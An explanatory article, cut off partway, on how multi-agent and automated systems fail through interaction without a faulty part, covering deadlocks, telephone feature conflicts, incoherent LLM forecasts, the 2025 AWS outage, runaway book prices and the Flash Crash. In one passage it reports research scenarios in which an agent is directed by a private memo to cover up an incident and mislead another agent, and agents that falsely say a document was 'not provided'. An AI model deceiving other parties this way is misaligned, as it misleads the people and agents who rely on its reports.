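# System failures that arise from the interaction of AI agents, with no faulty agent

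## What does it mean for a system to fail when no agent is at fault?

A multi-agent system is a group of computer programs, called agents, that act on their own and influence one another. Such a system can fail because one agent breaks, but it can also fail when every agent does exactly what its designers asked, because of the way the agents' actions combine. Engineers have known about such failures for decades in computers that run several programs at once, and the same failures now occur in systems whose agents run on large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots.

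The smallest case needs two agents. A supplier uses one agent to send customers their contract and another to send the price schedule. Each agent has an instruction to send its document only after the other confirms that it has sent its own. Both documents are ready, but neither agent has anything to confirm, so both wait and the customer receives nothing. Anyone who inspects either agent alone finds that it followed its instruction.

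Programmers call this a deadlock. *SyncPlan* (2026), a method for coordinating language-model agents over long tasks, detects deadlocks with a wait graph, which has a point for each agent and an arrow from each agent to the one it is waiting for. If the arrows form a circle, no agent on the circle can move. The supplier's wait graph has two arrows. Neither is a mistake by itself, since making one agent wait for another is how most work gets done in the right order, but together they form a circle. Whoever wrote the two instructions may well have made the mistake, but that puts the fault outside the two agents.

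### The parts of a multi-agent system

An agent is a program that observes, decides and acts repeatedly towards a goal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, emphasises the repetition. In its account, an agent plans a step, acts, looks at the outcome and plans again, so a program that answers one prompt and stops is not an agent. A component is any part of a system that has its own specification, which describes what the part must do and lets an inspector judge it by itself. Agents are components, and so are currency converters, checkers and the scheduler that decides which agent runs next. Some of a specification is written down and some is only implied, such as the requirement that a booking agent not book the same seat twice.

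A coupling is any channel by which one agent's output affects another's behaviour. It can be a message, a file that both agents edit, or a price that a rival's program reads, so two agents can affect each other for weeks without exchanging a message. A coupling's protocol is the set of rules that govern it, including who speaks when, who checks what, and when the exchange stops. In the supplier's case, the protocol is the two instructions taken together, which nobody ever wrote down as a single protocol. A handoff is the point at which one agent passes work or information to another. A trace is the record of messages and actions in one run of the system, and it is often all that an investigator has afterwards.

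In many systems that run on language models, an orchestrator agent splits the user's request among worker agents, and a reviewer agent checks the result before it goes to the user. Suppose the request is for a report on competitors' prices. The orchestrator messages one worker to collect the prices and another to write the text, the workers exchange material through a shared folder, and the reviewer can return the draft up to twice before it must accept or reject it. The messages and the folder are couplings, the limit of two returns is part of the protocol, and passing the draft to the reviewer is a handoff. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that the workers generally cannot see the whole task. Commercial coding tools already launch parallel workers in this way, but in mid-2026 Reid and colleagues had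 not yet seen a company deliberately connect agents across several business functions.

### Three readings of "the agent behaved acceptably"

A system fails with no agent at fault when every agent behaved acceptably, which can mean at least three things. On the specification reading, an agent behaved acceptably if it met its written specification. On the information reading, it behaved acceptably if its actions were reasonable given what it could see at the time. On the substitution reading, it behaved acceptably if replacing it alone with a competent substitute would not have prevented the failure.

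The two waiting agents are not at fault on any reading. They followed their instructions, they had no sign that the other document had been sent, and a competent substitute with the same instruction would also have waited. The readings can give different results if the case changes slightly. Suppose the contract agent had also put the wrong date on its contract, breaking its specification even though it had the right date in front of it. The customer would still have received nothing if a careful agent had taken its place, so the contract agent is not at fault on the substitution reading, though it is on the other two.

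The opposite happens in an example that Reid and colleagues made up for their 2025 report. During a power cut, an agent that manages the electrical grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is still fragile but no longer about to bring down its neighbours. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes "stable" to mean "fixed", as it does in public relations, and tells residents to resume normal use. Demand surges and the substation fails again. Each agent used the word as its own field uses it, and Reid and colleagues attribute the failure to the gap between the two meanings, not to an error. Yet replacing the announcer with an agent that asked what "stable" meant would have prevented the second blackout, as would replacing the grid agent with one that reported "stable but fragile". Both agents are therefore at fault under the substitution reading, though neither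 is under the specification and information readings.

An agent can also break its specification while acting reasonably on the information it has. Suppose a sales agent must quote from the current price list, but the folder it reads holds last month's list under the name "current". The agent breaks its specification by quoting from the old list, as any sensible reader of that folder would. Conversely, if the schedule agent writes "I am waiting for you" and the contract agent keeps waiting for a week, the contract agent is still following its instruction, but hardly anyone would call its conduct reasonable.

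An interaction failure is a failure of the whole system in which each component met its own specification. This definition uses the specification reading of fault mostly for practical reasons. The substitution reading, which counts a component as faulty if replacing it would have prevented the failure, requires rerunning the system or guessing how a rerun would go. It can also clear components that failed: if a payment needs two approvals and both approving agents crash, replacing either one leaves the payment unmade, so neither crash counts as a fault. With a specification, an inspector can check the components one at a time, though this may require other agents' records. *CoLFA* (2026), a method for tracing failures in such systems, notes that those records may contain the requirements and inputs that decide whether a step was an error. The verdict can also be no better than the specification,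 since any agent meets one that is vague enough.

### Four kinds of failure

The familiar kind of system failure comes from a faulty component. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 recorded runs of agents that act for different people or organisations. In one run, an agent reported that it could not access the web because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages with a short script. The agent misjudged its own abilities, so the fix is to correct it.

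The supplier's case shows that a system can fail without a broken component, but a system can also have a broken component and still succeed. In *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, Han (2026) replayed runs in which he had deliberately broken the step that decides which evidence to admit, for instance by making it count two copies of one news story as independent reports. The system still gave the right answer in 43 of 72 such runs. In one run from the same benchmark, the agent that combined the evidence spotted the duplicate itself.

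Error propagation occurs when one component's mistake spreads to others. In another invented example from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A procurement agent orders material for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. Most of the agents that caused this company-wide damage worked properly with the number they had, but the damage would not have happened without the forecasting agent's mistake.

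Deliberate harm needs its own class because an agent can cause it while following its specification exactly. Shekkizhar and colleagues built security scenarios in which one agent receives a private memo directing it to cover up what happened in an incident, while another agent holds the only evidence. The first agent is doing what its principal (the person or organisation it works for) wants, so it is not at fault by that brief alone. The case is different because the agent aims to mislead the other side.

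The remaining kind, interaction failures, involve neither a first mistake nor a hostile agent. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues includes an example set in a retail company. A forecasting agent correctly spots a craze for old games consoles and predicts that demand will rise by 300%. The inventory agent orders many consoles, assuming prices will stay the same. The pricing agent, using the same forecast, raises the price by 250%. Demand collapses as the stock arrives, even though each agent pursued its own objective reasonably.

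### Why borderline cases are common

Even the console example is open to dispute. Its source classifies it as a weakness of the agents, which fail to model what other agents are about to do. Whether that weakness is a fault depends on whether the inventory agent's specification includes, even by implication, a duty to find out what the pricing agent has planned, and written instructions rarely make this clear.

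The 2026 framework by Reid and colleagues gives an example in which a contractor asks a company chatbot for flights and a hotel for a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate request that doesn't include a departure airport. The booking agent assumes the usual case, an executive flying business class from head office, and books a flight from the wrong airport in a seat that is too expensive. Whether this is a component fault or an interaction failure depends on whether a booking agent must ask when a detail is missing. If it need not ask, neither agent is at fault, since the chatbot reported correctly and the booking agent made an assumption that is normally right.

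Fault is even harder to assign when some agents have the role of catching other agents' errors. Suppose an agent invents a fact and the reviewer misses it two steps later. This looks like error propagation, but *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for assigning responsibility in failed runs, attributes the failure to the reviewer because the run could still have recovered until the reviewer let the fact through. Neither label is wrong, since they follow from different conventions about which duty matters.

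Orchestrators cause a different difficulty because they write the other agents' specifications while the system runs. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tested how well 27 language models write instructions for a team of agents. For one pair of similar handoffs, the models sent the instruction to a role that did not own the work at average rates of 23.7% and 26.6%. They also left out background that a role needed. A worker that carries out a wrong instruction has still met the only specification it was given. The orchestrator is the faulty component if it had been told which role owned each task, but otherwise the fault lies at least partly in how the system fits together.

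The evidence is often too thin to decide whether an agent was at fault. In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues examined, lead agents routinely filed their reports before their peers had replied. This may be haste or a sensible way to avoid waiting forever, since current systems give an agent no means of telling a slow reply from a deadlock. In other runs, an agent stated that a document was "not provided" when a peer it had never contacted had the document. An outsider cannot tell that honest mistake from a lie without logs of what each agent did, so the same behaviour could be classified as a faulty component or as deliberate harm.

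### What the distinction changes about repair

If the supplier replaced its contract agent with the most capable model on the market, the customer would still receive nothing as long as the new agent obeyed its instruction. Greater obedience makes the deadlock more certain, because an agent that sometimes ignored its instructions would occasionally send the contract.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) provides experimental evidence for something close to this. It puts language-model agents into the dining philosophers problem, a standard puzzle about shared resources. Five agents sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at the same moment, each holds one fork and waits for another. With Gemini 2.5 Flash running all five agents at once, 90% of 30 episodes ended in deadlock. With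 the same model, adding a paragraph to the prompt that made even-numbered agents reach right first and odd-numbered agents reach left first reduced deadlock to zero in 20 episodes. Three rounds of discussion before each move also brought it to zero, while a single round hardly helped (86.7%). A baseline that picked legal moves at random deadlocked in 13.3% of episodes. All five language models deadlocked more often than that, though the gap to the best of them, GPT-5.2 at 25%, is within the margin of error.

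The samples are small, the prompt comparison used a single model, and the count of deadlocks includes episodes in which agents only delayed until time ran out. GPT-5.2 did far better than Gemini, so the experiment doesn't show that the choice of model is irrelevant. But it changed the model for all five agents together and never tested giving a better model to only one.

A classical result about the puzzle is that the deadlock cannot occur if one agent reverses its order and reaches for the other fork first, so a change to a single agent can cure this failure after all. But the same change to any of the five would work, so it is odd to call one of them the culprit, and the cure works only because the others keep the old order. If the operator retrained the model that all five share to reach right first, the deadlock would return, with each agent holding its right fork and waiting for its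 left. The repair is to give neighbours different rules, which changes the protocol even when it is made by adding a sentence to one agent's prompt.

Other work intervenes on the couplings directly. In *SyncPlan*, the coordinator makes a new plan whenever a cycle appears in the wait graph. *DIG to Heal* (2026) looks for damaging patterns in the flow of events between agents and repairs them by adding information to a message or rerouting it, without changing the agents' internals. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) offers a language for writing protocols that cannot deadlock, whichever models fill the roles. The guarantee covers only the coordination, so a single model call may still never finish.

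Han concludes that whether to change the rules or strengthen the agents depends on where the failure arose, so a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong repair. For example, rerouting messages would not have corrected the forecasting agent that read 10.5K as 105K. A check on its forecast might have stopped the order for materials, but the agent would still misread the next chart.

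## How can parts that are each correct make an incorrect system?

Users judge a system by results that several components produce together, but a specification usually covers one component at a time. For instance, neither of the supplier's agents was instructed that both documents must arrive.

Agents that never wait for each other can fail in the same way. Suppose two agents each book a one-hour job on the same machine, which has eight free hours today. Any free hour is a correct booking for either agent, but in eight of the 64 possible pairs of bookings, both jobs fall in the same hour. Testing each agent separately would not catch this, because the rule that the hours must differ applies only to the pair. Correct parts guarantee a correct system only if every combination of their acceptable outputs is also acceptable.

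### Promises that depend on other components

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a method for proving that a whole system works from facts about its components. Each component guarantees a result provided its surroundings behave in a stated way. A currency converter, for example, might guarantee correct amounts in euros provided the table of exchange rates is less than a day old. If another component guarantees to refresh the table every night, the two guarantees together show that the amounts will be correct. In general, if component M guarantees G whenever A holds, and component N guarantees A, then M and N together guarantee G. An engineer can chain such steps through a large system without examining every combination of outputs.

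The method also makes it easier to see how correct components can make a faulty system. A component may rely on an assumption that no other component guarantees. Suppose the owner of the refreshing program sets it to run once a week to save money, as its specification permits. Both programs still meet their specifications, but the converter's specification only covers fresh tables, so for most of the week customers get amounts based on old rates.

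The assumptions can also be circular, as they were for the supplier's two agents. Each agent's assumption is among the other's guarantees, so a careless check would pass the pair. But both guarantees still hold if neither agent ever sends its document, because neither guarantees that it will send first.

Circular promises can establish that something bad never happens, as long as each step depends only on earlier ones, but they can't establish that something good eventually will. Suppose two shops' pricing programs each copy the other's price from the day before, starting from 80 dollars. Each program keeps its price at or below 100 dollars if the other's price was at or below 100 on every earlier day. Both prices start below 100, so they stay below it on the second day, the third day and every day after. It is also true that each program's price will eventually fall below 50 if the other's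 does, yet both prices stay at 80 for ever. If the programs add a markup when they copy, even the ceiling of 100 fails, because the loop gain, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies the price, is then above 1.

### Call waiting and call forwarding

Telephone companies ran into these problems on a large scale. Computer-controlled switches, which arrived in the 1960s, let them add optional functions, called features, to the basic service. Different developers wrote the features at different times and usually tested each one in isolation, according to *Feature interaction*, a review of the field by Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002).

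Two telephone features can react to a busy line. Call waiting alerts a customer who is already on the phone to a second call and lets them switch between the two. Call forwarding when busy sends the second call to another number. If a customer subscribes to both features and a second call comes in, the network can't do both. Whichever feature takes the call, the other fails to do what the customer expects.

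Braithwaite and Atlee's *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions* (1994) models how one telephone feature can block another. It describes the basic telephone service as a state machine, which is a list of states, such as "ringing" or "active", with rules for moving between them. Each feature is another machine stacked on top. Before the basic machine changes state, it sends a notice through the stack from top to bottom, and any feature can pass the notice on or consume it. Call waiting consumes the notice that the line is busy and holds the new call instead. A forwarding feature lower in the stack that needed the same notice would never receive it.

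On its own, call forwarding does exactly what its description requires. But the description leaves out the assumption that no other feature will deal with the busy line first. No feature guarantees this, and the developer of call waiting had no reason to. Engineers can resolve the conflict by giving each feature a priority, but Zave (1999) points out in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* that the lower-priority feature then doesn't act in a situation where its own description requires it to.

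The conflict is harder to find when the features belong to different customers. In an example from Calder and colleagues, customer A blocks outgoing calls to C, and customer B forwards calls to C when busy. If A rings B while B is busy, the network either connects A to the blocked number or doesn't forward the call, even though neither customer has chosen features that conflict with each other.

The features alone don't always determine which outcome is correct. In one of Zave's examples, Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Bob is Alice's secretary and is sitting at Carol's desk, a call to Alice should go on to Carol. If Bob is on holiday and Alice has borrowed his office, the call should stop at Bob's phone instead of going on to Bob's secretary. The features and their settings are the same in both cases, so even a complete specification of forwarding would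 not determine where the call should go. Zave also stresses that many interactions are useful, as when a directory of nicknames lets the phone display "Alice" instead of a number.

Circular failures also occur in telephone networks. Zave describes an office worker whose phone forwards every call to a mobility service, which forwards it to wherever she is. When she is at her desk, the call loops between the phone and the service. In another example, Alice and Bob each ask a feature called Call ASAP to connect them as soon as both phones are free. The two copies start at about the same time, block each other, and both set a timer to try again. They can keep failing even though both phones are idle between attempts. A copy calling an ordinary busy line would eventually succeed, but here each copy is blocked by another following the same rule. If each waited a random time before retrying, their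 attempts would soon stop coinciding.

Some repairs changed the rules that the features shared. On Bell's calling cards, the # key started a new call, but a voice-mail system used the same key to mark the end of a mailbox number or password, so a customer who called voice mail with a calling card could not use both functions. Bell introduced a new signal, holding the key for at least two seconds, according to Bredereke's lecture slides *Feature Orientation Considered Harmful*.

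Engineers could not find all such conflicts by hand. Braithwaite and Atlee wrote that telephone companies had implemented thousands of features. Even one thousand features make 499,500 pairs, and some conflicts arise only when three features or several customers are involved. In *Feature interactions in telecommunications systems*, Cameron and Velthuijsen (1993) sorted the remedies into avoiding, detecting and resolving interactions, and found that every existing approach was only a partial solution.

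### Forecasts that contradict each other

When an orchestrator splits a forecasting question among language models, their answers can each be coherent but contradict one another. Suppose one model gives a probability of 0.60 that a bill will pass, and another gives 0.55 that it won't. Each is a valid probability on its own, but the two must add up to 1, and they add up to 1.15. If the system uses these probabilities as the prices at which it buys bets that pay 1 dollar when they come true, someone can sell it both bets for 1.15 dollars. Exactly one will pay, so the system loses 15 cents whether or not the bill passes.

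The size of the contradiction can be measured as a distance. With the first quote on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, all the coherent pairs lie on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The distance from (0.60, 0.55) to that line is 0.15/√2, or about 0.106. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, calls this distance the compositional residual. For larger sets of questions, the residual is the distance from the assembled quotes to the nearest set of quotes that a single probability distribution could produce.

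Kotawala proves that coherent components always form a coherent system if and only if no constraint links one component's answers to another's. The result covers systems that take the answer to each question from a single component, as an orchestrator does when it saves money by sending questions to specialists. Averaging every component's answer to every question would remove the contradiction. The first component would have to quote 0.40 against the bill and the second 0.45 for it, so the averages would be 0.525 for and 0.475 against, which sum to 1. But a system with four components would pay for four times as many answers.

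To find out how often the contradiction occurs, Kotawala took sets of logically related questions from an existing test of forecasting consistency and from the prediction market Polymarket. Four mid-sized models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the questions. He adjusted each model's forecasts so that they were coherent across each set. He then took the answer to each question from a model chosen at random, which gave 1,876 mixed sets.

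| Relation between the questions | Share of sets with a non-zero residual |
|---|---|
| Partition: exactly one of several outcomes occurs | 94% |
| Negation: an event and its opposite | 66% |
| Disjunction: A, B, and "A or B" | 43% |
| Conjunction: A, B, and "A and B" | 33% |

The shares differ because some relations leave more room for disagreement. The probabilities of the outcomes in a partition must add up to exactly 1, whereas the probability of "A and B" can lie anywhere in a range that depends on the probabilities of A and B. A non-zero residual can also be tiny, and in half of the bets that Kotawala later scored it was 0.004 or less. But some were very large. When four specialists each saw one sector in a question about the year's largest stock-market listing by an American AI start-up, their quoted probabilities added up to 2.50. None of them knew that the four sectors covered all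 the possibilities.

Differences between models explain only part of this. When Kotawala replaced the four models with four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, between 22% and 60% of the average residual remained, depending on the relation. A later test on the partitions used larger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The contradictions were smaller, with the average residual falling from 0.118 to 0.072, but the share of sets with some contradiction rose slightly to 97.8%.

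Kotawala's repair replaces the quotes with the nearest coherent ones, an operation called projection. In the example of the bill, it subtracts 0.075 from each quote and gives 0.525 and 0.475. The repair takes about a millisecond for a partition and needs no further model call. If the true probabilities are coherent, the total squared error always falls by at least the square of the residual. Suppose the true probability that the bill passes is 0.70. The total squared error then falls from 0.0725 to 0.06125, a drop of 0.01125, which is the square of the residual, 0.106. But the repair moves the more accurate quote, 0.60, further from the truth, because projection does not identify which component was less accurate.

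On questions whose outcomes were known, the repaired forecasts were more accurate for partitions, negations and conjunctions, with no clear gain for disjunctions. A bettor who spread stakes in proportion to the raw quotes did noticeably worse than one who used the repaired quotes. That advantage almost disappeared with betting rules that already correct for contradictions.

Kotawala also tried three remedies that relied on language models:

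- **Web search.** Giving the specialists search results raised the average residual on 30 partitions from 0.260 to 0.283.
- **A fuller prompt.** Telling each specialist about the partition lowered the average to 0.066, but 53% of the partitions still had a residual above 0.05.
- **A model that combines the quotes.** This lowered the average on 100 partitions from 0.214 to 0.028, though 15% stayed above 0.05 and seven partitions got worse.

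The last two remedies removed many contradictions but not all of them. Kotawala acknowledges that the comparison favours projection, because he gave the projection the exact constraints while the models had to infer them from text. In a separate test, a frontier reasoning model that could repeatedly question the specialists left no contradictions in 200 runs, but it needed between six and seven calls per question, while projection needs one.

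Most of the experiment simulated the assignment of questions, so the percentages don't measure how often deployed systems contradict themselves. In a smaller test, a model chose the specialists for 20 partitions. This halved the average residual compared with random assignment, but all 20 partitions still contained a contradiction.

Adding components can also make a system worse when there is no hidden constraint between them. In Liu's *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), an agent built on a small Llama model scored 0.233 on a question-answering test with tools alone, and 0.177 after Liu added planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. A formula that gave each part a fixed positive or negative effect, regardless of the other parts, explained about 92% of the variation across all 32 combinations of the five parts. Planning usually lowered the score, so removing it was a sensible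 repair. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the differences were within the noise.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, the database service DynamoDB became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB. Its computers were still running, but the DNS record for its main regional address was empty. DNS is the internet's directory, which turns a service's name into the numerical addresses of its machines.

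AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the automation that maintained the record. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan that says which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of a program called the Enactor, each in a different group of data centres, apply the plans to a list of service addresses, or endpoints. The copies work independently so that the others can carry on if one fails. The failure unfolded as follows:

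1. One Enactor took up a plan, checked that it was newer than the last one applied, and started work. It then met unusually long delays and had to keep retrying.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied one of them to every endpoint.
3. The fast Enactor started its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same time the slow Enactor reached the main regional endpoint and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was by then out of date.
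5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the active one, and all the endpoint's addresses went with it.
6. Without an active plan, the system was in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another. Operators had to intervene by hand.

Both Enactors followed the procedure that AWS describes. The slow one checked at the start that its plan was newer, which was enough only if the plan would still be newer when it finished. The clean-up deleted very old plans, which was safe only if they were no longer in use. Both conditions normally held because Enactors finish quickly, but no component guaranteed them. Each write to an endpoint was a transaction, which kept two Enactors from leaving a mixture of two plans but did not stop an older plan from replacing a newer one. Repeating the check at each write would have closed that gap. A clean-up that never deleted the active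 plan would also have prevented the failure.

AWS says that a "latent defect" in the DNS management system triggered the incident, and it gives the root cause as a "latent race condition", a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order. It also describes the race as an unlikely interaction between two Enactors. These descriptions are compatible because AWS places the defect in the system that contains both Enactors. Whether an Enactor was faulty by itself depends on its specification. It complied if it only had to check the plan's age once before starting, but not if it had to make sure that an old plan never replaced a newer one.

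Engineers restored the DNS information by 2:25 the next morning, but the recovery exposed another missing guarantee. The service that launches virtual machines had fallen behind in sending network settings to new machines. A separate health checker brought the machines into service before their settings arrived, so its checks sometimes failed on healthy equipment. As the results alternated between healthy and failed, the system repeatedly removed equipment from DNS and put it back. The extra work slowed the health checker, which triggered an automatic switch that took still more capacity out of service. Engineers stopped this by turning the switch off.

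### What verification of the whole can do

Formal verification uses mathematical methods to prove that a system has a stated property. One common form is model checking, in which a program explores every state that a model of the system can reach. If engineers had modelled two Enactors, their clean-up and delays of any length, and had checked whether the regional record could ever become empty, a model checker could have found the order of events that emptied it, however unlikely. Ordinary tests would probably have missed it because they rarely include the long delay it required.

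Checking a whole system is difficult because its parts can interact in so many ways. Two programs that take ten steps each can interleave their steps in 184,756 ways, and three such programs in about 5.5 trillion. Many of these orders lead to the same state, which saves a lot of work, but as components are added, the number of states can still exceed what any computer can check. Assume-guarantee reasoning helps by letting engineers check each component against a short description of the others.

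Much of the value of a formal model comes from writing it. Calder and colleagues observe that this forces engineers to state their assumptions, and that wrong or ambiguous assumptions often cause feature interactions. But in 2002 they judged that most published results in their field were still proofs of concept. A proof also establishes only the property it concerns. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that formal verification takes its specification as given, so someone must still judge whether the specification matches what people want. They also show that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it will always keep its goal, though proofs about particular systems are still possible.

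Agents that take their instructions in ordinary language are harder to verify. An Enactor's procedure has definite steps that an engineer can model. An instruction such as "keep the customer informed" doesn't define which messages are permitted, so a model checker has nothing exact to test. A language model's replies are also hard to describe in advance. An engineer who allowed for every possible reply could prove very few useful properties. If the engineer instead assumed that the replies would be sensible, the proof would depend on an assumption that no component guarantees. Kotawala's method has the same limit. It works when the system declares how the questions relate, for example in a fixed output format, but recovering those relations from free conversation is an open problem.

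Engineers can still verify the parts of a system that don't depend on meaning, as the deadlock-free protocols show. They can verify more if a fixed format restricts a field to a few defined values. In the power-cut example, a protocol could require the grid agent to report either "repaired" or "holding, keep demand low", and engineers could then prove that the announcer never invites normal use after the second report. The proof would cover which fixed announcement the announcer chooses, but if the announcer wrote its own text, someone would still have to check the wording.

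## How do pricing programs drive one another's prices to absurd or harmful levels?

Pricing programs fail together because many of them set a price based on a rival's price, and the rival's program may be responding to theirs. Prices can then reach absurd levels within days or even minutes. They can also settle above the competitive level, which is harder to notice because the prices look normal. These interactions are easier to model than conversations, because a price is a single number that every program reads the same way.

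### The book about flies

In April 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook by Peter Lawrence. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

Eisen (2011) reports in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that he kept reloading the book's Amazon page until he could predict both sellers' prices. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Goucher (2011), in *Algorithmic traders gone wild*, recomputed the two ratios and found that they varied by only about one part in a million.

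Each rule makes sense for a shop. The seller profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Bordeebook deliberately charged more than profnath, and Eisen guesses that it didn't own the book. It had far more customer ratings, so some buyers might pay extra to deal with it. It would then have to buy a copy elsewhere, and a 27% markup would cover that purchase.

Each round multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684, so the price grows tenfold in about 9.7 rounds. The recorded prices fit this closely. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives bordeebook's first price as $2,198,177.95. Two rounds should raise that to about $3,536,675, which is within a dollar of Eisen's reading at the end of the next day. Ten rounds should raise the first price to about $23,698,700, and the price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93.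 According to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), which cites CNN, Eisen had been watching since 8 April.

On 19 April profnath's price fell to 106.23 dollars, and bordeebook's followed to 134.97. Bordeebook's price was again 1.27059 times profnath's, so its program was still applying its markup and only profnath's side had changed. A week later, The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) reported that profnath had dropped out of the contest. If the two programs had started from about the 19 April prices, they would have needed some 41 rounds to reach the prices of the first day, so the loop may have run for about six weeks before anyone looked.

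### When prices explode, collapse or settle

Suppose one seller repeatedly sets its price at *u* times its rival's, and the rival responds by setting its own at *m* times the seller's. If the rival's price starts at *P*, it is (*um*)ⁿ*P* after *n* rounds. The price grows without limit if the product *um*, called the loop gain, is above 1, shrinks towards zero if it is below 1, and stays at *P* if it is exactly 1.

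The outcome depends on both sellers' pricing rules. A 27% markup or a 0.17% undercut is harmless against a seller with a fixed price. But once a rival undercuts by 0.17%, any markup above about 0.17% makes the price grow exponentially. If bordeebook had instead copied profnath's rule, the loop gain would have been 0.9966 and the price would have halved every 204 rounds. That would take nearly seven months at one round a day, or less than four minutes at one round a second.

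Prices can also settle at a sensible level if the rules contain a fixed amount, such as the seller's cost. Suppose each seller charges 10 dollars plus half the rival's price. Whatever the starting prices, both approach 20 dollars, because the distance from 20 halves with every move. The fixed amount keeps prices from falling to zero, and they don't grow without limit because the loop gain is only 0.25.

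A price cap stops runaway increases even if only one seller has it. If bordeebook had refused to charge more than 200 dollars, its price would have stuck there and profnath's at 199.66, because a program at its cap no longer raises its price in response to its rival. A floor stops a collapse in the same way. But the limit then determines the price, regardless of what buyers would pay. People are also much less likely to notice a book stuck at 200 dollars than one at 23 million, so a cap can make the failure less obvious and allow it to persist. Eisen noted that neither program had a "sanity check" on its prices. A check that alerted a person would have let someone fix the cause as well as the price.

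### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs can form the same kind of loop much faster. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down over 4%, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, which regulate American futures and share markets, published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) that September. The executive summary, reprinted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), begins its explanation with a single large sale.

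At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. An E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The program was set to sell 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. The company had earlier needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using manual trading and programs that also factored in price and time. This time the sale took 20 minutes.

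High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very fast, probably bought the first batch. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts, so they soon started selling too. Their trading raised the market's volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, because they were mostly passing the same contracts among themselves. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds.

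The post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) interprets the official account as a feedback loop, and a simplified calculation shows how each sale could lead to more than one further sale. If each contract that the fund sold led to ten trades in the next minute, the program, with its limit of 9% of volume, would sell another 0.9 of a contract in response, and the effect would die away. With twelve trades it would sell 1.08, and the sales would grow. The calculation leaves out most of the market, because real volume had many other sources, but it shows why a 9% limit, which sounds cautious, offers little protection when other programs pass the same contracts back and forth.

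At 2:45:28 the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. The fund's program kept selling by the same rule until about 2:51 while prices rose.

A second crisis, in individual shares, involved safety features. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that stopped trading when prices moved too far, so that a person could check what was happening. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but many firms paused at about the same time, leaving hardly any buyers while ordinary investors' sell orders kept arriving. Some of these orders were filled at a penny a share, against placeholder bids that firms post only because they must quote a price. Other trades took place at 100,000 dollars a share. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades. The futures exchange's pause worked better because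 it stopped buyers and sellers together.

### The dispute over the cause

The futures exchange, CME, rejected the emphasis on the fund. In a response quoted in *Misunderstood Finance* (2010), it pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of that day's E-Mini volume and called the orders legitimate and consistent with market practice. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) also cites an analysis by the data company Nanex, which found that the fund sold most of its contracts after the market reached its lowest point.

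The official figures partly support Nanex's account. The fund sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and the other 40,000, or 53%, during the recovery. But the first 35,000 were worth about $1.9 billion, and the fund sold them while buyers were scarce. Over the same 13 minutes, traders changing their longer-term holdings, including the fund, together sold 30,000 more contracts than they bought.

Other researchers put more weight on the market's own dynamics. *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) cites a study that attributed 95% of trading at the peak of the crash to "endogenous triggering effects", or trades setting off other trades. In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit".

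The Flash Crash is not a clean example of an interaction failure, because deliberate harm may have contributed to it. The British trader Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade, and prosecutors had linked his orders to the crash. But the loop between the fund's program and the high-frequency traders doesn't depend on him, since each program in it followed its own rule.

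### The price that competition should produce

Runaway prices end when somebody notices them, so economists worry more about programs that keep prices moderately too high for a long time. They compare these prices with those in Bertrand competition, a model in which sellers set prices and buyers go to the cheapest.

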